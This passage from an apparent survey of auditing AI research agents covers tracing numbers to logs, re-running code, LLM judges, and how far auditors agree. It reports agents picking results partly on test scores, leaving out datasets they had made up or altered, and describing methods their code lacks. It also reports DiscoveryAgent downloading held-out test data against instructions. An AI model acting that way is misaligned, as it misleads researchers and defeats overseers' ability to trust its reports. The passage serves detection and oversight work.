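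A system's design can lead it to report a score from the wrong run. In one paper, AI Scientist-v2 reported a score of 25.39, but the code it submitted scored 22.79. The higher score came from a later experiment in which the system had removed part of the method. The writing model had received summaries from all stages of the search and took the score from the wrong one. Four of the system's seven failed score checks had this cause. Checking only that the reported number appeared in the files would have missed this error, because 25.39 was there. In one of the four papers the reported score was too low, so the model wasn't always picking the most flattering number.

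Tracing a number to its run isn't enough if the paper describes the wrong method. One AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score of 3,311, within 3 percent of the average the auditors got when they reran the code. But the paper described a scheduling algorithm with three special techniques, none of which were in the code, so a reader who built the described algorithm would have no reason to expect that score.

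Science One was the only system that did well on every check, but on each check another system came close or did equally well. DeepScientist had one fewer confirmed score, and AI Scientist-v2 also cited only works that exist. The samples were small enough that a system whose scores could be confirmed only 78 percent of the time would still have 12 out of 12 confirmed about one time in 20.

The same team developed Science One and the audit, so the system was built to meet the standard the audit measures. The team also had to adapt the other four systems to the tasks. It attributes most of AI Scientist-v2's rule violations to a poor fit with the tasks, and advises against comparing that system with the others on rule violations or method-code alignment.

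The audit also missed a violation in Science One's own code. On one problem, three systems raised their scores by rearranging values between columns. A majority of the five judges flagged this only for AI-Researcher. Just one judge flagged it for Science One, so the paper counted as clean. Meng and colleagues disclose this and manually confirmed the failures that the first three checks flagged, but they didn't systematically look for faults the audit missed. An audit by another team would be stronger evidence for Science One's lead.

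### What the agent has to save

All these methods depend on records made at the time of the experiment. *Paper Pilot* (2026) proposes a paper-writing system that would link every reported number to the code version, data, seed, software environment, logs and outputs. In the running example, the records for candidate 212 and its confirmation test could include the following.

| Record | Example | What a reader can check |
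|---|---|---|
| Plan written beforehand | 50 runs, seeds 1001 to 1050 | Whether any planned runs are missing |
| Code version and configuration | Candidate 212, learning rate 0.02 | Which change the score belongs to |
| Seed | 1001 | Whether the same run gives the same score |
| Log for each run | 0.990 bits per byte after five minutes | Whether the reported number is correct |
| Time and file hash | Plan saved at 09:00, first run at 09:05 | Whether anyone changed the files later |

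In *ReproBridge* (2026), an independent auditor traces each reported value to its output, run record and script, and uses hashes and timestamps to check that the files are the originals. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so it changes if anyone edits the file. The hashes and timestamps are useful only if the agent can't rewrite them, so a separate program should store them.

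A reader needs the plan to notice work that never happened, as with Fable 5's four missing runs. Rasheed and colleagues describe an agent that planned to repeat its cross-validation, a test that divides the data into k parts, for several values of k. After later changes, the code tested only one value, but the paper still described the full set. Checking the reported result against the log would not reveal the missing tests, because the two would still match.

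A method can also change during the work. In an example from *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026), an agent intends to add a component to a model but ends up replacing another part with it. The resulting score is real, but it does not measure the effect of adding the component. The paper calls this kind of unresolved mismatch "claim drift".

Many agent developers don't release enough to make these checks possible. In the survey of 24 systems by Ding and colleagues, 83 percent had code available, 71 percent had prompts, 67 percent had an account of how the developers selected their results, and 38 percent had seeds or execution traces. The survey didn't test whether the code still ran. It also counted seeds and traces together, and a seed alone lets a reader repeat a run but doesn't show where a number in the paper came from. The share of systems with complete logs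 could therefore be lower than 38 percent.

*Beyond the Text* (2026) found similar gaps in individual projects. Of the 188 repositories it examined, each containing an agent-written report, its code and its results, 92 had too little evidence for a reliable check. *Position* (2026) proposes requiring machine-learning researchers to submit logs with their papers, so that reviewers can compare the logs with the reported numbers. It argues for starting with logs because common experiment software already produces them and they raise fewer privacy, licensing and security problems than code.

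## How well re-running and auditing catch errors

Besides tracing numbers, an outside auditor with complete records can compare the described method with the code, run the code again, or repeat the study with new code or new data. Each of these checks takes more work than the one before, and each can miss errors that another would find.

### From reading the report to a new experiment

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) distinguish reproducing a result from replicating it. Reproduction uses the original data, and the checker either reruns the original code or works only from the information in the paper. Replication applies similar methods to new data. The table also includes two kinds of reading and gives rough times for one candidate in the running example.

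| Check | Work for one candidate | What a pass supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the report | Minutes | The claims fit together | Invented numbers, undisclosed changes |
| Reading it with the code and logs | Ten minutes to a few hours | The numbers and method match the records | Subtle bugs, altered logs |
| Re-execution | One more run | The submitted code gives the reported score | Bugs, leaks, the wrong method |
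| New implementation by someone else | Days | The described method gives the result | Faults in the shared data |
| New experiment | Days, plus new data | The finding holds beyond the original data | Faults in the basic design |

Re-running a script repeats any bug in it. Suppose an agent's training script accidentally includes the validation text in the training data, which lowers the score from 0.998 to 0.950 bits per byte. Running the script again gives the same 0.950 because the leak is still there. A script that only prints "0.950" without training anything would also pass this check.

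A failed re-run can also mislead if the agent didn't record its seed. If the standard deviation between seeds is 0.002, the difference between two runs of the same script has a standard deviation of 0.002 × √2, or about 0.0028. The auditor would have to accept differences of up to about 0.0055 to avoid rejecting many honest reports. That is more than the 0.005 gain that a useless candidate can show by luck, so a single re-run can expose only large false claims.

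Reimplementing the script can expose the leak. If another programmer writes it from the agent's description, without seeing the agent's code, the new version will probably score about 0.998. The auditor then knows that at least one script is wrong or the description left something out. Running both scripts on the same small batch of text and comparing their outputs at each step can show where they diverge. But if both scripts read the same faulty data file, they can produce the same wrong score.

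A new experiment tests whether the finding holds in other settings, such as on a different collection of text. This goes further than a confirmation run, which usually keeps the agent's code and changes only the seeds and test data. But a negative result is harder to interpret, because the original report could still be accurate. A change that helps a model learn English prose may do nothing for computer code.

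### What a reader misses without the logs

Someone who reads only the finished paper can do little better than chance at detecting errors. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two research agents, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2, for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, picking misleading metrics, and reporting only the experiments that did best on the test data.

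Luo and colleagues had agents find a hidden rule that sorts sequences of coloured shapes into two groups. They invented the task so that the agents' language models couldn't have seen the answers in training. To look for leaks, they reversed 20 or 30 percent of the test labels without telling the agents, so even a perfect rule would score only about 80 or 70 percent.

AI Scientist-v2 reported scores between 97 and 100 percent in four of its 20 runs. Neither agent had trained on the test data. In the suspicious runs, AI Scientist-v2 had used a small part of the dataset or made up a new one, and it sometimes left this out of its papers. The trap therefore caught a different fault from the one it was designed for. It would have missed an agent that replaced the dataset but reported a score below the ceiling.

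Luo and colleagues also tested how the agents choose which result to report. They took five experiments from the same project and swapped their test scores so that the one with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. AI Scientist-v2 chose that experiment in 82 percent of trials before the swap and 31.5 percent afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share fell from 78.5 to 43.5 percent. Both agents were selecting partly on test scores, which inflates the reported result, and a reader who sees only the chosen experiment can't detect this.

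Luo and colleagues then asked an LLM judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find the four faults. For each fault, it examined 200 projects, half of which had the fault. The table shows the share of faulty projects it caught and the share of sound ones it wrongly flagged.

| Fault | Paper alone: caught | Paper alone: wrongly flagged | With logs and code: caught | With logs and code: wrongly flagged |
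|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmark | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Leaked test data | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misleading metric | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Only the best result reported | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

When given only the paper, the judge flagged sound projects almost as often as faulty ones, and its overall accuracy was 51 percent. Adding the logs and code raised its accuracy to 74 percent. The code helped the judge detect leaks because the line that puts test data into the training set is in the code and usually not in the paper.

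Even the better judge would raise many false alarms where faults are rare. If 100 of 1,000 papers had a fault, it would flag about 78 of them and 270 sound ones, so only 22 percent of its flags would be right. It could also catch a smaller share of real faults, because Luo and colleagues inserted many of the leaks and misleading metrics by hand and changed the logs to match, and such faults may be easier to spot than an agent's own mistakes.

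An auditor that can also run the code can raise few false alarms. *FabScore*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a system that extracts each numerical result and figure label from a paper, then has a coding agent check every claim by reading and running the code. A human evaluation confirmed 98.6 percent of the fabrications the system reported. The system classed 21.2 percent of the claims in 144 papers as fabricated, and AI reviewers had missed more than 85 percent of these.

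In *FabScore*, "fabrication" covers more than invented numbers. The most common type was an experiment that the system hadn't implemented as the paper described, which could still have produced a real score. The 98.6 percent figure measures precision, so it doesn't account for fabrications the program missed. About 21 percent of the claims would be fabricated if the program caught every fabrication, and about 42 percent if it caught only half.

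Acceptance by a conference offered limited protection against fabrication. More than 70 percent of the AI-authored conference submissions contained at least one fabrication by this definition, as did 59.3 percent of the accepted submissions.

### Records that an auditor can search

Logs are more useful if the auditor can find the relevant line. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built a research agent that saves a checkpoint after every action, with the code, the results and a short report. They took 50 claims from its study of variable stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. An auditor running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then had to find the false ones. They repeated the test with five different selections of claims.

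The auditor's F1 score was 0.965 with the records and 0.268 with the report alone. F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of errors found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, an auditor that flags 25 claims and gets 24 right has a precision, recall and F1 of 0.96. Flagging all 50 claims would give a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The score of 0.268 is far below that, which suggests the auditor flagged few of the false claims when it had only the report.

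The same auditor model did worse with the records of two other research agents. One of their reports said 58.7 percent of stars had data in a particular colour band, when it was actually 44.3 percent. Only three of six audits caught this, because the relevant summary only pointed to another file. In another case, the report dropped a warning that the agent had used the same validation data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed this because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

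Queen and colleagues also gave eight human reviewers an hour each to find errors that the researchers had inserted into a paper. Four had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the checkpoints and an audit agent that could search them. Reviewers with the audit agent found an average of 3.5 inserted errors each, while the four without it found one error in total, an average of 0.25.

The gap is large, but with so few people in each group its size is uncertain. The second group had both better records and an agent to search them, so the experiment can't separate the two benefits. Of the 33 problems this group reported, 14 matched an inserted error. The other 19 could be real faults in the original work or false alarms. The audit agent raised at least one false alarm, a supposed numerical error that it withdrew after a reviewer challenged it.

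An audit also found an error that nobody had planted. In an earlier study of proteins, DiscoveryAgent had downloaded held-out test data despite instructions not to. An audit agent traced the download to a particular round. The researchers restored the checkpoint from the end of round five, blocked the download and continued. Without the checkpoints, they might have had to repeat the entire study.

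### When the score returns but the method doesn't match

Auditors often can't run anything because files are missing. Of the 92 agent-written projects in *Beyond the Text* that had too little evidence to check, 79 lacked a dataset or a trained model, ten had no code, and three had no report. Requiring agents to submit only their code would therefore still leave most of these projects uncheckable.

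The other 96 projects allow a direct comparison between reading code and running it. In 33 of them, re-running the code gave the reported score. But eight of those 33 had code that didn't match the paper's claims, and an auditor who only re-ran the code would have accepted all eight. One project, for example, reported that a new technique had reduced an error measure from 0.1829 to 0.1539, but its code used a different technique.

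*Beyond the Text* tests an audit program called ReAgent that combines both checks. It first lists a paper's claims and looks for the code behind each one, then runs the relevant experiments. It is allowed to correct a file path or install missing software, but not to change the method. The table compares its code-reading stage with OpenAI's coding agent Codex and an auditor adapted from Luo and colleagues' judge. The counts are calculated from the published accuracy and recall figures.

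| Auditor | Mismatched projects caught, out of 28 | Other projects wrongly flagged, out of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| ReAgent | 23 | 16 |
| Codex | 19 | 47 |
| Adapted judge | 28 | 66 |

The adapted judge caught every mismatch only because it flagged 94 of the 96 projects. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since its designers built it to find different faults. ReAgent was much more selective, but 16 of its 39 flags were wrong. ReAgent's overall accuracy was 71 percent, counting a project as correct only if both the code reading and the re-execution gave the right answer.

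An auditor can also blame the agent for a failure that has another cause. One project reported an image-quality score of 32.24. ReAgent got 30.66, but it could run only part of the experiment because the file that should have contained the trained model was a web page. It classed the result as "blocked" instead of "mismatched". In another project, Codex simplified an experiment to save computing time and wrongly concluded that nobody could verify the reported improvement. ReAgent ran the full evaluation and got the reported score.

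The two checks seem to miss different errors. ReAgent's code-reading stage caught 7 of the 8 mismatches that re-execution had missed (88 percent), compared with 82 percent of all mismatches. Eight cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they give no sign that errors missed by one check are harder to catch with the other.

The community of 936 agents mentioned earlier published its studies on alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers. When reviewers checked important criticisms by running the code and comparing the data, the main conclusion changed in 77 of 156 cases, according to the Vietnamese news site Soha.

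The 77 reversals in 156 cases probably overstate the error rate across all the community's studies, because those cases had attracted important criticism. If each case was a different study, the reversals amount to about 8 percent of all 936 studies, though some of the unchecked ones may also be wrong. The reversal count is also less certain than the other figures in this section, since Soha credits another news site for its account of the experiment.

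### Why a second audit needs different errors

Suppose an agent reports 1,000 results, of which 300 are false. An audit catches 80 percent of the false results and wrongly flags 10 percent of the sound ones, so it removes 240 false results and 70 sound ones. Of the 690 that pass, 60 are false, or 8.7 percent.

The researcher could send these 690 results to a second auditor with the same error rates. How much this helps depends on whether both auditors miss the same results.

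| Stage | False results left | Sound results left | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any audit | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| After the first audit | 60 | 630 | 8.7% |
| After a second, with independent errors | 12 | 567 | 2.1% |
| After a second, with partly shared errors | 45 | 567 | 7.4% |
| After a second, with the same errors | 60 | 630 | 8.7% |

If the two auditors' errors are independent, the second catches 80 percent of the remaining 60 false results. If it makes exactly the same errors as the first, it catches none, and their agreement gives the researcher false confidence. The row for partly shared errors uses an assumed catch rate of one quarter. Han's model of correlated checks, described earlier, shows the same problem in longer series.

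The researcher can measure how much the auditors' misses overlap by planting known errors. Suppose two auditors each check the same 100 false results and each catches 80. If their misses are independent, both should miss about 4 of the same results. If they both miss the same 15, the second has caught 5 of the 20 that the first missed, which is the quarter used in the table. Counting each auditor's catches separately would not reveal the overlap, because each count is 80 in both cases.

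The agent that wrote the report is usually a poor choice to check it, because it may repeat its own mistake, as Fable 5's checker did. A fresh copy of the same model has no memory of the work, but it may still make the same mistake about how a metric works.

Research by Song (2026), cited by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, found that a reviewer from another model can catch errors that a reviewer from the same model misses, although the reviewer's ability matters as much as its independence. In the example, a fully independent auditor that catches only 20 percent of the 60 false results would leave 48. A stronger auditor that shares some of the first auditor's errors but catches half of the false results would leave 30.

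Checks of different types may be more independent of each other than checks of the same type run by different models. An LLM that reads the code and a program that runs it use different evidence, so they are less likely to make the same mistake. The claim-to-evidence checker and the LLM verifier complemented each other in this way.

A second audit wrongly flags additional sound results. The first audit's 310 flags include 70 sound results, or 23 percent. An independent second audit flags another 48 false results and 63 sound ones, so 57 percent of its flags are wrong. After both audits, the researcher loses 133 of the 700 sound results unless someone checks the flags.

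### How far two judges agree

An LLM judge can grade consistently and still be wrong. The official judge for *Into the Unknown*, GPT-6 Astra, graded every paper four times. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that all four gradings agreed on 90 percent of the criteria, and that the integrity verdict changed between gradings for only 11 of the 135 papers. The judge's results are therefore repeatable, but running it again adds little information.

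To test a different judge, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers with the same instructions and criteria. It passed 12 of them on integrity, while the official judge passed 6. The two judges agreed on 22 papers. Of the other eight, Opus 5.5 passed seven and the official judge passed one.

Nobody has established which judge was right about those eight papers. If the official judge was right, Opus 5.5 passed 7 of the 24 papers that should have failed. If Opus 5.5 was right, the official judge failed 7 of the 12 papers that should have passed. Readers can therefore learn little from one judge's pass rate unless people have checked a sample of its verdicts.

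The judges agreed on 81 percent of the individual integrity criteria, which sounds high. But both passed most criteria, so they would often agree by chance. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.38 here, which implies a chance agreement of about 70 percent. The two judges achieved a little over a third of the possible improvement over chance.

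A judge may also favour agents from its own company. The table shows the average share of integrity criteria that each judge failed.

| Developer of the agent | Official judge, from OpenAI | Second judge, from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Open-weight models | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Opus 5.5 was more lenient towards every group. In percentage points, the failure rate fell most for Anthropic's agents, which could be favouritism, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. In relative terms, it fell most for OpenAI's agents, by more than 60 percent, compared with about half for Anthropic's. The judges also ran in different software, which could explain part of the gap between them.

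Both judges put the three groups in the same order, with OpenAI's agents first. Such a broad ranking deserves more confidence than an exact percentage of honest papers. But the ranking is based on only 30 papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues chose them to include some that had passed, so the 6 and 12 passes don't estimate the pass rates for the full benchmark.

### The human baseline

Papers by human researchers also often fail these checks. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* describes a study in which SAI Labs used AI agents to re-run experiments from 168 papers selected for oral presentation at ICML 2026. Ninety-two of the papers had at least five testable claims. The agents reproduced more than two claims in only 34 of these, and more than 80 percent of the claims in eight.

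A similar share of agent-written projects in *Beyond the Text*, 33 of 96, reproduced their reported scores. This doesn't show that humans and agents are equally reliable, because the study of human papers instead counted papers with at least three reproduced claims. The human papers may also have failed because of missing files, expensive experiments or mistakes by the checking agents. A low reproduction rate is therefore weak evidence that the original claims were false, for both human and agent work.

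Papers written by humans also contain errors that can be found without re-running the experiments. Qazinform reports that a study led by Stanford researchers used an AI tool to look for objective mistakes in the formulas, calculations and figures of papers from NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference. The average number of mistakes found per paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. These counts depend on the tool's accuracy, and some of the rise could be due to longer papers.

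Two AI judges rated 202 papers by the alphaXiv agents as more rigorous, on average, than comparable human preprints (papers that haven't yet gone through peer review), according to *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), a Russian news report. The judges didn't know which papers were written by agents.

| Criterion, out of 10 | Agents | Humans |
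|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

A high score for rigour doesn't show that the experiments were sound. Times Higher Education quotes the organisers as calling the novelty and significance ratings "text-based". If the judges rated rigour in the same way, they could reward an agent for describing seeds, controls and limitations without knowing whether the description matched its code. LLM judges may also prefer text written by LLMs. The reversals that Soha reports are a reason to be especially cautious about the 9.32 score for matching claims to evidence.

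A separate count gives some support to the lower ratings for novelty. According to Times Higher Education, 89 percent of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20 percent of the agents' papers. The 0.4-point gap in the ratings barely reflects this large difference.

### Where people should spend their time

People can't review everything that automated audits flag. Reviewing the 310 results flagged in the example would take about 52 hours at ten minutes each. The researcher should start with the ones that matter most, such as a change that the agent's later experiments build on or a result that someone plans to publish.

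The value of a check depends on how much a false result would waste. Suppose the researcher is about to use a candidate in a training run that takes 2,000 GPU-hours and would be wasted if the reported gain were false. After one audit, the chance that the gain is false is 8.7 percent, so the expected waste is 174 GPU-hours. A further independent check that catches 80 percent of false results would save an average of 139 GPU-hours, so it is worth doing if it takes 40. If the planned training run took only 100 GPU-hours, the same check would save an average of 7 and would not be worth doing.

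For the results they examine, reviewers should first compare the described method with the code and logs, since such mismatches were the most common fault in *Into the Unknown*. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a paper that reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320. An audit agent can point to the relevant lines, and the reviewer can then decide whether the difference matters.

Human review is also useful for results on which two auditors disagree. For example, a person's decisions on the eight disputed papers would show which auditor to trust more, while another opinion on a paper that both had failed would probably change nothing.

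Reviewers should also check a random sample of the results that every auditor has passed, because otherwise they will never find the errors that all the auditors miss. If a reviewer checks 50 of these results and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 6 percent, because at 6 percent the chance of finding none would be only about 5 percent (0.94⁵⁰). At ten minutes each, this takes a little over eight hours. The reviewer will find only the errors they can recognise in that time, so a few of the 50 should get a more thorough check, such as a new implementation.

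Auditing doesn't show whether a question was worth asking. Even though agents reviewed one another's work, people at alphaXiv still had to sort through the papers to find the results that deserved attention. A reviewer who only checks numbers may approve hundreds of accurate reports on minor variations of an existing benchmark.
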